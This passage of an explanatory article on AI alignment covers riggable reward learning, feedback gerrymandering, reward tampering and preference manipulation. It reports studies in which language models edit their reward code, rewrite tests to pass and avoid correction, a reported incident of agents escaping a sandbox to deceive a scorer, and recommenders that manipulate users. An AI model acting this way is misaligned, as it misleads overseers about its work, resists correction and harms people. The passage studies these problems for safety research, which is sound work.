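Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that a system with an unriggable learning process never does it if it follows the best policy for that process. They also prove that a single *relabelling* can turn any riggable process into one that leads to this behaviour. A relabelling consistently replaces the reward functions the process can arrive at without changing the process's structure.

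If a process is riggable, then at some point two actions lead to different expected reward functions. The proof relabels the reward functions so that one of these actions is worse by 1 under every function but leads to a function that gives higher rewards. The system then takes the worse action to end up with that function. A riggable process may behave well with the reward functions in a particular test, but this doesn't guarantee that it will behave well with others.

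### Treating the reward function as a fact

An assistance game avoids rigging in principle, because the person's θ exists before the system acts and the system can only find out what it is. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls this approach direct learning. It shows that, under certain assumptions, the system's only reason to influence the person's feedback is to make it more informative about the reward function.

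As with learning from behaviour alone, the weak point is that the designer has to supply the rule that connects feedback to θ. If the rule assumes that people give approximately rational feedback, the system will misinterpret feedback that it has corrupted.

In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, discuss how much protection assistance games give. Shah argues that a system with the best policy for such a game will not rig its learning relative to its initial beliefs. Armstrong accepts this if those beliefs concern things truly beyond the system's influence, but he points out that some learning rules only appear to meet this condition. For example, a system could start with even odds that the programmer wants cake or death, and update on whatever the programmer tells it. If death is easier to provide,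 the system gains by getting the programmer to say "death".

Uninfluenceability protects the choice of reward function, but the person may need protection too, because even a fixed reward function can reward behaviour that looks like rigging. Armstrong gives the example of a person who wants an operation only if they consent to it. A medical system that expects the operation to go well can gain by talking the person into it. A critical comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* gives a more extreme example, a reward function that counts the person's smiles. The system can't change this function, so the learning process is unriggable, but the system would still gain by giving the person drugs that make them smile.

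### Learning what the person would have said

Armstrong and colleagues also present a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. They explain it with a reward function that someone writes down and puts in an envelope:

- If the system has to maximise what somebody wrote an hour ago, it can't affect the contents.
- If it has to maximise what the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the note itself.
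- If it has to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the system on, it can still write a note, but the note tells it nothing about what it needs to know.

The last instruction is *counterfactual*, meaning that it refers to something that didn't happen. To apply it to a learning process, the designer picks a fixed default policy π₀. For each possible environment, the system works out what would have happened under π₀ and what the original process would have learned:

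P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h)

The comparison system's default policy on the grid is to walk to the mother, so the answer she would give counts no matter what the system actually does. When the system already knows she would say "banker", it can go straight to the money.

For the food-ordering system, the default might be to ask about dinner every Sunday at noon. The system would then gain nothing by asking on Thursday night, because its target is what the person would have said on Sunday. The method stops the system from choosing the more convenient answer, but the designer still has to decide which answer reflects the person's preference.

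The method also requires a reliable model of an imagined world that nobody observes. Everitt and colleagues say that the system can learn such a model if people's feedback comes from stable causes that work the same way in the real and the imagined world. That is plausible for one question about dinner, but much less so after the person has lived with the system for two years, because nobody can observe what the same person would want without it. The calculations can also require a lot of computing power.

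The system may also ignore a genuine correction. Suppose the person tries a lentil dish that the system ordered and decides to give up meat. If they would not have made this decision under the default policy, the system may keep ordering meat. Everitt and colleagues add that both direct and counterfactual learning leave the system with an incentive to gather information, which could extend to forcefully interrogating the person.

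### Correction while the system is running

People want to be able to correct a system after they have switched it on. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable. The corrections people make depend on what they have seen the system do, so the system can influence those corrections through its choice of actions.

This result is awkward because the chance to correct mistakes is one of the main reasons for learning from people. To make learning uninfluenceable, designers must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". If they get this wrong, the system may treat later objections as irrelevant. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a compromise could be almost unriggable and still easy to modify.

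Everitt and colleagues suggest one compromise, in which the system learns in an uninfluenceable way but plans as if nobody will ever change its learning process. It then has no incentive to prevent such a change, and people can replace the process if it causes trouble, though they still have to notice that something is wrong.

A system will rig a riggable learning process only if it can predict how its actions will affect what it learns and its training rewards it for exploiting this. However, some learning processes drift in a convenient direction without any planning.

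### Offering less and learning less

Shao and colleagues warn that if Coco, the desktop assistant, learned only from reactions to its offers, it could learn to make fewer offers and so receive less feedback.

Reactions to Coco's offers can show when it should have stayed silent, but not when it should have spoken up. Each round of correction would therefore push it towards silence, which produces no reactions to learn from.

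Suppose a person would welcome help with 30% of their spreadsheets. Coco can discover this if it offers help; otherwise, it keeps the rule that the person doesn't want help with spreadsheets. Coco's actions affect what it can expect to learn, so the process is riggable if we treat the learned rule as a reward function.

The danger was real because the models rarely offered help before adaptation. The three that Shao and colleagues tested did so at only 8% to 19% of the moments when the simulated people wanted help, which would have given the models very little feedback to learn from.

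Coco also searches for missed chances to help, which corrects it when it offers too little help. It then makes new offers, and people's reactions can confirm or overturn its guess that they wanted help. But the search relies on the same model that made the original decision, and someone who calmly does a slow job by hand may leave no sign for it to find. The user study has a similar gap because it counted only explicit requests as misses, which Shao and colleagues acknowledge may underestimate how often people wanted help.

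A system can also steer the result by choosing what to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this with a simulated shopping assistant. A language model chose the sponsored product in 16 of 40 cases (40%) after a neutral question, and in 28 of 40 (70%) after a question targeted at the sponsor's interests. These 28 included all 16 cases where the sponsored product was the best and 12 where it was not. Merely mentioning the platform's incentive changed no choices. The shoppers were also simulated, so the size of the effect on real customers is unknown.

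### Choosing who judges what

*Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studies the choice of whom to ask. Suppose an organisation wants a model to reflect its community's views on which chatbot answers are unsafe. Alice tends to be stricter than Bob about health but more lenient about politics. If Alice judges a health answer and Bob a political one, the model learns from two strict judgments, whereas if they swap, it learns from two lenient ones. Under either assignment, both people judge honestly and do the same amount of work.

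Liu and colleagues simulated this with existing human judgments. A *collector* used people's past judgments to assign them to new items, without access to their judgments of those items. It had to keep each person's workload and the number of judges per item the same. In the chatbot tests, it also had to keep the demographic mix of each item's judges the same. A separate model then learned to predict the average judgment from the content alone.

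The researchers compared the result with models trained on assignments that ignored past judgments. They used chatbot data from a collection called DICES and ratings of how hazardous road scenes looked in short videos.

| Test | People | Items per person | Change in share flagged (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety, split 1 | 104 | 3 | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
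| Chatbot safety, split 2 | 104 | 3 | +5.0 | 0.05 to 12.7 |
| Chatbot safety, larger collection | 144 | 3 | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| Chatbot safety, larger collection, more items | 144 | 9 | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |
| Road hazards, steered up | 48 | 18 | +12.5 | 8.6 to 16.9 |
| Road hazards, steered down | 48 | 18 | −9.5 | −13.7 to −6.0 |

Steering clearly worked for the road videos and in two of the chatbot tests. The result for split 2 is borderline, and the interval for the test with nine items per person includes zero. In that test, the estimate was −5.5 points when the researchers compared against a different set of neutral assignments. Models trained on different neutral assignments also disagreed on 13% of decisions, so which person judges which item can affect a model's decisions even when nobody is trying to steer it.

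On the road videos, the models steered up and down gave average ratings 7.04 points apart on a 100-point scale. As a control, the researchers kept each person's record of strict and lenient judgments but shuffled which videos these belonged to, and the gap disappeared (−0.23 points). A collector who can't change workloads therefore has to know what each person is strict about, not just that they are generally strict. A system learns this by observing people for a long time.

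Ordinary accuracy checks may miss the problem. On the road videos, the model steered down had a mean squared error of 0.0424, close to the neutral models' 0.0419, but the model steered up did noticeably worse, at 0.0485.

Liu and colleagues prove that a collector can reverse a group's majority preferences by choosing who compares which options, even if everyone answers honestly. In their example, a group of 27 people favours one ranking of three options by 15 to 12 on every pair. Each person compares one pair, so each pair gets nine judgments, and the collector assigns people to pairs so that all three votes go 6 to 3 the other way. This takes a specially constructed group, and the collector would have to know everyone's views.

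The collector in these experiments is separate from the model that learns. A system that selected its own judges would play both roles, like a child who knows what each parent will say and chooses which one to ask.

The most effective remedy that Liu and colleagues tested was to have a public rule that did not depend on people's judgments fix half of the assignments. This reduced the gap on the road videos from 7.04 to 2.76 points with the same number of judgments. They also tried fixing how many items of each type a person judged. This reduced the gap on the road videos, but not clearly for chatbot safety, where the groups of similar items did not match the way people disagreed. Liu and colleagues recommend that audits record how the collector assigned people to items and what information it had about them, as well as how much each person contributed.

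## Reward tampering

A system that chooses whom to ask still learns from honest answers, and the mechanism that turns those answers into a reward function still works as designed. A system could also interfere with that mechanism. Everitt and colleagues define *reward tampering* as inappropriate influence on the reward process, which includes the reward function, the feedback that trains it and its inputs. They separate the *observed reward*, which the system receives, from the *intended reward*, which it would receive if the reward matched what people wanted. Tampering raises the observed reward by weakening its link to the intended reward.

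### The reward function, the feedback and the inputs

Suppose a household robot cleans the kitchen every evening. A camera photographs the result, and a program in a stored file turns the photograph into a score. The person can also press a button to rate the work, and these ratings update the file. The robot could tamper in three places:

- It could edit the file, which is its reward function, so that every photograph gets the top score.
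- It could press the rating button itself, or hide the button from a dissatisfied person. This corrupts the feedback that trains the reward function.
- It could tape a picture of a clean kitchen over the lens. The file and the ratings stay as they were, but the file now scores a false input.

Everitt and colleagues group the file and the button together, because interfering with either one leaves the robot with the wrong reward function.

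The robot also influences the file when it cleans well, since the person then gives it a good rating. Everitt and colleagues separate this from tampering by looking at the conditions the person takes for granted, for example that nobody else presses the button. The person expects the file to end up matching what they want as long as these conditions hold. A system tampers with its reward function if it makes one of them fail. For the camera, the designer allows some variation in how the image relates to the kitchen. For example, if the camera sits on the robot's head, the image may change whenever the robot looks around.

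So nobody can identify tampering from a record of actions and rewards alone. Someone first has to specify which part of the world counts as the reward function and what the robot is allowed to do to it.

Now suppose the file gives a point for every plate the robot loads into the dishwasher, and the robot repeatedly removes and reloads the same plate. The robot is exploiting a badly written rule. This is not tampering, because the file, the button and the camera all work correctly. A better rule would stop this behavior, but even a perfect rule would not prevent tampering by a robot that can replace it. Researchers often use *reward hacking* for both problems, which makes their results harder to interpret.

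The boundary between tampering with the input and exploiting a flawed reward is less clear if the robot pushes dirty dishes into a cupboard. The camera still shows exactly what is in front of it, but Everitt and colleagues ask whether the image still reflects the features that matter for the task, which is why a picture taped over the lens counts as tampering. Hiding the dishes is input tampering if the person relied on the photograph to reveal every dirty dish. But if the designer knew that the camera couldn't see into cupboards and rewarded clear surfaces anyway, the fault is in the reward rule. Everitt and colleagues concede that input tampering is itself a way of exploiting a flawed reward.

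The related term *wireheading* comes from experiments in the 1950s, in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed a button to stimulate it and forgot to eat. Some writers use the word for reward tampering in general. Everitt and colleagues use it only for tampering with the reward function's code or output, which includes editing the file but not pressing the rating button.

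### When a system has an incentive to tamper

A *causal influence diagram* shows which parts of a situation can affect which others. Squares represent the system's decisions, diamonds represent rewards and circles represent everything else. An arrow from one shape to another means that the first can affect the second, except that arrows into a decision show what information the system has when it decides. A system can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward.

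The kitchen robot's diagram contains two such chains:

tonight's action → state of the kitchen → tomorrow's reward

tonight's action → contents of the file → tomorrow's reward

The designer wants the robot to earn reward only through the first chain. But the reward at time t is R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the kitchen and Θₜ is the contents of the file, and the robot's earlier actions can change both. Suppose the robot earns 1 each evening the kitchen is clean and 0 when it is dirty. Editing the file takes a whole evening and earns nothing that evening, but every later evening earns 10 whatever the robot does. Over a week, the robot earns 7 by cleaning every evening and 60 by editing the file on the first.

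An incentive can exist only if the diagram contains a chain, and even then it may not. For instance, if the file already gave every photograph the top score, the robot would gain nothing by editing it. The diagram also can't show whether a particular system could find the exploit.

### Judging future plans by the present reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who studied programs that can rewrite their own code, proposed a remedy in 2007. At time k, the system scores all its plans with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues describe this as replacing the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) with the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ). The kitchen robot would then score the whole week with tonight's file. Editing the file would score 0 because it would lead to seven dirty kitchens, while cleaning would still score 7.

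This removes the reason to inflate the score but can create a reason to resist correction. Suppose the person plans to change the file so that the robot stops clearing their papers off the table. The current file gives a low score to a table covered in papers, so a robot that foresees the change gains by preventing it. As with the replaceable learning process in the previous section, the robot has no reason to resist if it plans as if nobody will change the file.

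Everitt and colleagues compare the options in a small grid where the system should bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. The initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks instead. A person corrects the reward function if the system walks past them. The system can also step on squares that reverse the value of rocks or diamonds.

| System | Best behaviour by its own measure |
|---|---|
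| Maximises observed reward | Makes rocks and diamonds both valuable, then collects both |
| Uses the present function and plans for changes to it | Avoids the person and collects rocks |
| Uses the present function and ignores future changes | Lets the person correct it and collects diamonds |

With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, the first system observes a reward of 3, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1.

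The third system behaves well if two assumptions hold. The reward function must affect the world only through the system's actions, and it must score states of the world, not the contents of later reward functions. The first assumption can fail when others can read the reward function, because the system might then change the function to convince them that the system will cooperate.

A system that ignores changes to its reward function also has no reason to protect that function from accidents. It can undo its own work, for example by filling the goal area with rocks and clearing them out after a correction. If its current reward function contains a mistake, the system keeps following it until somebody corrects it. Whether a system ignores changes may depend on how it learned. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of acting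 optimally from now on, may naturally produce systems that ignore changes. Some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions the system actually takes next, may produce systems that plan for them.

### Separating approval from the action taken

Ordinary training credits each rating to the action that came before it. If the robot tampers with the button and a high rating follows, training makes tampering more likely. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed breaking this connection. The robot takes one action, a, while the person rates another, a′, which the training program draws independently from the same policy π. Training then uses the rating to make a′ more or less likely.

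Suppose the action taken adds c(a) to whatever rating comes next. The average update is

E[∇log π(a′) × (approval(a′) + c(a))] = E[∇log π(a′) × approval(a′)]

Here ∇log π(a′) is the change to the policy that makes a′ more likely. It averages to zero over the policy's own actions, and a′ is independent of a, so the term with c(a) drops out. The inflated ratings go to whichever actions the person is rating, and their effects on the policy cancel over many rounds.

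The cancellation assumes that tampering affects every rating equally. A robot that made the button return a high rating only for questions about tampering would still reinforce tampering. Jamming the button so that every rating was the same wouldn't benefit the robot, but it would stop the robot from learning what the person wanted. The method also gives the person more work, because they have to rate actions by their likely consequences, including actions the robot hasn't taken.

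### Short horizons

Tampering often takes effort first and brings reward later, so a system that counts only immediate reward has less reason to do it. With a horizon of one evening, the kitchen robot gets 1 for cleaning and 0 for editing the file. With a horizon of two evenings, it gets 2 for cleaning and 10 for editing. A short horizon therefore helps only when the reward from tampering arrives after the horizon ends. It does nothing to prevent taping a picture over the lens just before the camera takes its photograph, which brings reward the same evening.

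A short-sighted robot also won't defrost the freezer if the benefit comes next week. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with a method called MONA. The system optimises one step at a time, but the reward for each step includes a human or other overseer's judgment of that step's long-term value. The system can then do preparatory work, but only where the overseer recognises it as useful.

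### Protecting what the reward function reads

None of these remedies fully solves the problem of a robot covering its camera. In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed that the reward function should score the system's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. A robot that has taped over the lens can still predict that it would see dirty dishes if it removed the tape, so it still believes the dishes are dirty and its reward doesn't rise.

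This works only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model might store this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite of the intended behaviour when combined with the second. Even with a stable model, the system could look for beliefs that the reward function misinterprets.

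If the robot navigates with the same camera that supplies the photograph, taping over the lens would blind it, which deters tampering. Using a separate camera for scoring removes that deterrent.

Everitt and colleagues doubt that locking away the file and the camera will work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable system may find a way around most defences. Their own remedies are meant to remove the reason to tamper, but the designer must still write a good reward function or learn one.

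### Models with access to their own reward code

In 2021, Everitt and colleagues thought existing systems mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model could learn to tamper from milder misbehaviour. They trained a model on a sequence of tasks that rewarded increasingly blatant cheating. The model could score well on early tasks by agreeing with a user's politics or praising poor work, and on later ones by altering a checklist so that unfinished items looked finished. In the final task, which the researchers used only for testing, the model had access to code presented as the program that calculated its reward.

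The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (0.14%), and in 7 of those it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A comparison model that had not gone through the curriculum never changed its reward in 100,000 trials, though the same rate would have produced about 137 cases. Retraining the model to stop cheating on the early tasks made tampering less common but did not eliminate it. Adding ordinary harmlessness training to the curriculum did not prevent it either.

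This is reward tampering in the strict sense, and the model did it without any training on the final task. However, the researchers had deliberately rewarded cheating at every earlier stage, and the behaviour was still rare. The experiment shows that a model rewarded for one kind of cheating can go on to another, but it does not estimate how often this happens in normal training.

A system that can practise tampering during training may do it far more often. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small language models programming problems to solve. A program that compiled earned 0.5, and one that passed every test earned another 3. The models could also rewrite the tests, though no prompt encouraged them to. Both models went through the same three phases, and the pattern held across five random starting points:

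1. Many attempts rewrote the tests from the very first step, but the models' programs usually failed the new tests as well.
2. After about 10 steps, the models turned to solving the problems, with limited success.
3. After about 25 steps, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time so that any program would pass, and this soon dominated.

The relapse depended on how hard it was to earn reward legitimately. When Wu and Tang supplied easier problems, the stronger model kept solving them and never relapsed, but the weaker one still did. When they limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training step, both models relapsed sooner.

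To discourage tampering, Wu and Tang compared models' internal activity on pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they involved an illegitimate shortcut, and found a pattern that distinguished the two. The pattern was stronger in a randomly chosen tampering attempt than in a randomly chosen legitimate one about 97% of the time. They then reduced the reward for attempts in which the pattern was unusually strong, which suppressed tampering more robustly than blocking the pattern while the model wrote its answers. But attempts in which the pattern has average strength aren't penalised, so training could still favour tampering that doesn't show up in this pattern.

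This is also tampering in the strict sense, under conditions that Wu and Tang deliberately created. They note that blocking access to the tests is generally simpler than their own remedy.

### Old test problems with newer models

The AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017, record both the observed reward and a hidden score for what the designers actually wanted. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, June 2026) tested four language models, including GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3, on text versions of these puzzles without telling them the goal.

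One puzzle comes close to input tampering. The system should water tomatoes, but one square makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini's average observed reward was 13.26 and its hidden score was 3.41, which fits the idea that it exploited the false view. But full use of the square would have brought the observed reward to about 55, and a model that doesn't know what the square does may have stepped on it by accident, so the evidence for deliberate tampering is weak.

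The other puzzles show ordinary reward hacking at most. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares to collect the same reward repeatedly instead of completing laps. Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploit, but the version of Qwen3 that reasons at length before acting completed the laps and earned more on both measures, with an observed reward of 24.07 against GPT-5-mini's 9.43.

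A good score could also be misleading. The same Qwen3 model did well on a puzzle that tests whether a system avoids being switched off. Its written reasoning showed that it walked into the square that interrupts it because it mistook the square for an object to collect, so its safe behaviour did not come from a disposition to accept interruption.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models directly on the observed reward. This widened the gap between observed and hidden reward because the models settled on strategies that worked well enough early on and never found the safer ones.

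### The evidence from later in 2026

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a July 2026 incident, outside any experiment on reward hacking, in which OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Feeding a scorer false results would be input tampering, but stealing the benchmark's answers would be ordinary reward hacking because it would leave the scorer intact.

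In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (October 2026) reviewed 19 studies of dangerous behaviour and graded each on whether it measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole behaviour and applied outside the experiment. They rated reward hacking "weakly plausible" based on two studies, one of which found that simple cheating generalised to direct reward tampering. The grade describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. They note that the rates were low and that nobody had confirmed the behaviour under natural conditions.

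The review covers systems only up to mid-2025, so it can't show how the models of late 2026 behave. Its studies were also chosen partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results. Even with that likely bias, the evidence did not justify a higher grade.

More recent experiments have found much higher rates of ordinary reward hacking. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. So a bad example can do harm in a system that learns from observation, even when the example is correctly labeled.

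In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published the broadest comparison so far, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It reports how often 20 models cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker and from Faisal.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
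| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are too large to be chance, but small differences mean little. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so you can't predict how a model will behave from its developer alone. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

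These rates cover more than reward tampering. Faisal explains that the test counts tampering with the scorer, but also crossing boundaries and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is harmful, but the agent didn't interfere with the process that judged its work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) similarly counts skipped checks and answers inferred from stray information alongside tampering with evaluation code.

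Tampering can also be hard to detect. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that people and language models can both be unreliable judges of whether an agent has cheated. Efroni therefore plants known exploits in the tasks so that a program can detect their use. This makes it possible to count more reliably how often agents use those exploits, but agents may also find others that nobody planted.

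Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public complaints about AI agents and lists test tampering as a separate category. A language model sorted the complaints, labeling 217 as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering, and a complaint can have both labels. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they cover only behavior that people noticed. An agent that alters tests in someone's project may not be receiving any reward at the time. The immediate harm is that the person relies on a test result that no longer shows whether the program works.

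## Changing the person's preferences

A system can raise its reward by changing what the person wants, without tampering with the reward function, the rating button or the camera. Suppose the food-ordering system gets someone to like pizza more. Their ratings of pizza are then honest, and the reward function that the system fits to those ratings is accurate, but the system earns more reward because pizza is easy to deliver. The learning process is riggable, and checking the ratings would not reveal this because they are all true.

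### Preference change, permissible change and manipulation

A person's preferences change when they rank outcomes differently than before. Someone who turns down a second breakfast because they are full has only changed state, and someone who takes another route after hearing about a road closure has changed a belief. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, think that cases like these generally shouldn't count as changes in the reward function. However, they warn that current reward learning methods can't separate moods, beliefs and biases from preferences, so a system may record a change in any of them as a change in what the person wants.

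Changing a person's preferences is permissible if they would endorse both the method and the purpose, and it is manipulation if they would object to either.

Suppose a doctor tells a patient with high blood pressure to eat less salt, and the patient starts ordering different food. The patient wanted to stay healthy all along and has only learned how. If the doctor exaggerates the danger to sell a treatment, the doctor is deceiving the patient, but the patient's underlying preference is still the same. A doctor who helps a smoker lose the desire for cigarettes does change a preference, at the smoker's request. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) also uses doctors as an example. Doctors could take control away from patients because they control access to prescriptions and much of what patients understand about their own health. Whether they do so depends on whether they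 act in what patients consider their own best interest.

A video feed might give someone a new taste for conspiracy theories through repeated exposure, because people who acquire this taste watch more videos. Nobody has explained this to the viewer, and most people would object to both the method and the purpose if someone described them beforehand.

A tutor can change a person just as deeply. A pupil who finds poetry dull may come to love it, and they couldn't have judged this change properly beforehand because they didn't yet know what there was to like. But the pupil knows what the tutor is trying to do, can argue about the poems and can stop the lessons. If the tutor kept the pupil coming back by making them anxious about exams, that would be manipulation even if the pupil ended up loving poetry.

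This test can be unreliable because a person's endorsement can change along with their preferences. The viewer might have refused the conspiracy videos in January but be glad of them by June.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues model this problem as a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, in which the parameter θ represents the person's current state of mind. The system's actions can change θ, unlike in an assistance game, where θ represents what the person wants and the system can't change it. Each value of θ has its own reward function, so the same event can receive different scores depending on the person's state of mind when they judge it.

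In their main example, a system repeatedly chooses whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state.

| Who is judging | Showing conspiracy theories | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system maximises the total of Bob's judgments, each made at the time of the action. Bob is in his natural state when he first sees a conspiracy theory, so that step scores −100. Every later one scores 100. Over H steps, the totals are

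- showing conspiracy theories every time: −100 + 100(H − 1)
- doing nothing: 10H

Over two steps, doing nothing scores 20 and showing conspiracy theories scores 0. Over three steps, showing conspiracy theories scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30, and over ten the scores are 800 and 100. With any horizon longer than two steps, the system therefore scores higher by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, because each click reflects what the person wants at that moment. They also prove a more general result for a person with two possible reward functions, whom the system can permanently switch from one to the other. A system with a long enough horizon will cause the switch if the best average reward is higher after it than without it.

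Accurate numbers would show that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist only if 100 points mean the same to him before and after the change. Carroll and colleagues note that this is disputed. Even if the points do mean the same, the way the change happened could still have wronged him, and the total doesn't measure that.

A shorter horizon would protect Bob, but it can encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait may please someone more than ordinary news at first, then leave them disillusioned with everything the feed shows. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose the clickbait because it doesn't account for that later loss, as a system with a longer horizon would. Carroll and colleagues say that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

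### Why the person's initial preferences are not a safe standard

The system could instead judge everything by the preferences Bob had at the start. If he was in his natural state then, it would leave him alone. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist, the best policy would be to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and to try to win him back if he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because as a conspiracy theorist Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories each time.

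The same problem could affect a therapy chatbot that learns a person's preferences while the person still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if the person would otherwise have come to question them.

Judging outcomes by a person's initial preferences doesn't remove the incentive to change the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that maximises reward by his initial preferences pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one, although he then scores every step at −10.

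A system that keeps updating its picture of the person can still slow down change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose assistants keep a running estimate of their values. At each step, three things happen:

- The estimate moves a fraction λ of the way towards the person's current values.
- The assistant's influence pulls the person's values a fraction α of the way back towards the estimate.
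- Experience pulls the person's values a fraction w of the way towards the values that suit their circumstances.

Suppose those circumstances change steadily by an amount v per step. If we leave out the influence of other people and random exploration, the equations imply that the person's values eventually trail behind their circumstances by

(v / w) × (1 + α/λ)

Without the assistant's influence, the gap would be v/w. If α is twice λ, the gap is three times as large. The assistant widens the gap because its estimate is slightly out of date, even though it has no incentive to hold the person back.

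In the model, people use an assistant more when its estimate of their values is close to their actual values. A person and their assistant can therefore agree while both lose touch with changing circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*. The model assumes that assistants pull people towards their past values, but it doesn't measure how strongly real assistants do this.

### Eight standards and how they fail

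Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose preferences the system should serve. They find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful.

| Standard | How the system judges its actions | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each moment | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist if the horizon is long enough |
| Final reward | By the person's preferences at the end | Favours changing Bob even over a single step |
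| Initial reward | By the person's preferences at the start | Locks preferences in, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts | By the preferences the person would have had at each moment without the system | Gives no credit for helping someone improve on this natural course, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | By current preferences, but preferences must develop as they would have without the system | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
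| Myopic reward | By current preferences, looking one step ahead | Chooses clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to know which set is correct |
| Unambiguous desirability | By every set of preferences the person could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

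These are simple, invented examples in which the system has access to every reward function. They show that each standard can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice.

"Doing nothing" is also hard to define for a feed, because a feed has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing news as the default and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

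Another of their examples shows why a better formula may not solve the problem. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want to do until she has started. Her numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would object to the conspiracy feed but approve of the trainer, and no rule that uses only these numbers can distinguish the two cases. We need other facts, such as whether Diana asked for a trainer and whether she can easily turn the nudges off.

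### Exploiting a person's weaknesses

A system can also exploit a person's irrationality without changing their preferences. As earlier sections explained, a system infers people's preferences better when it has the right model of how they fail to act on them. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) points out that a system can use the same model to exploit people.

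In their simulation, a recommender chooses one of 1,000 new videos each day and earns a reward of 1 if the person watches it to the end. Each video has five features related to what people enjoy, such as its storyline, and five related to tricks that keep people watching, such as cliffhangers. The person has five matching tastes and five matching weaknesses. The probability that they finish the video is

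exp(−(distance from tastes)² − (distance from weaknesses)²)

Only the person's tastes affect how much they benefit from a video. Gorman and Armstrong set this benefit at 10 − 100 × (distance from tastes)². Doing something else is worth 0, so a video that is only a moderate match leaves the person worse off than not watching.

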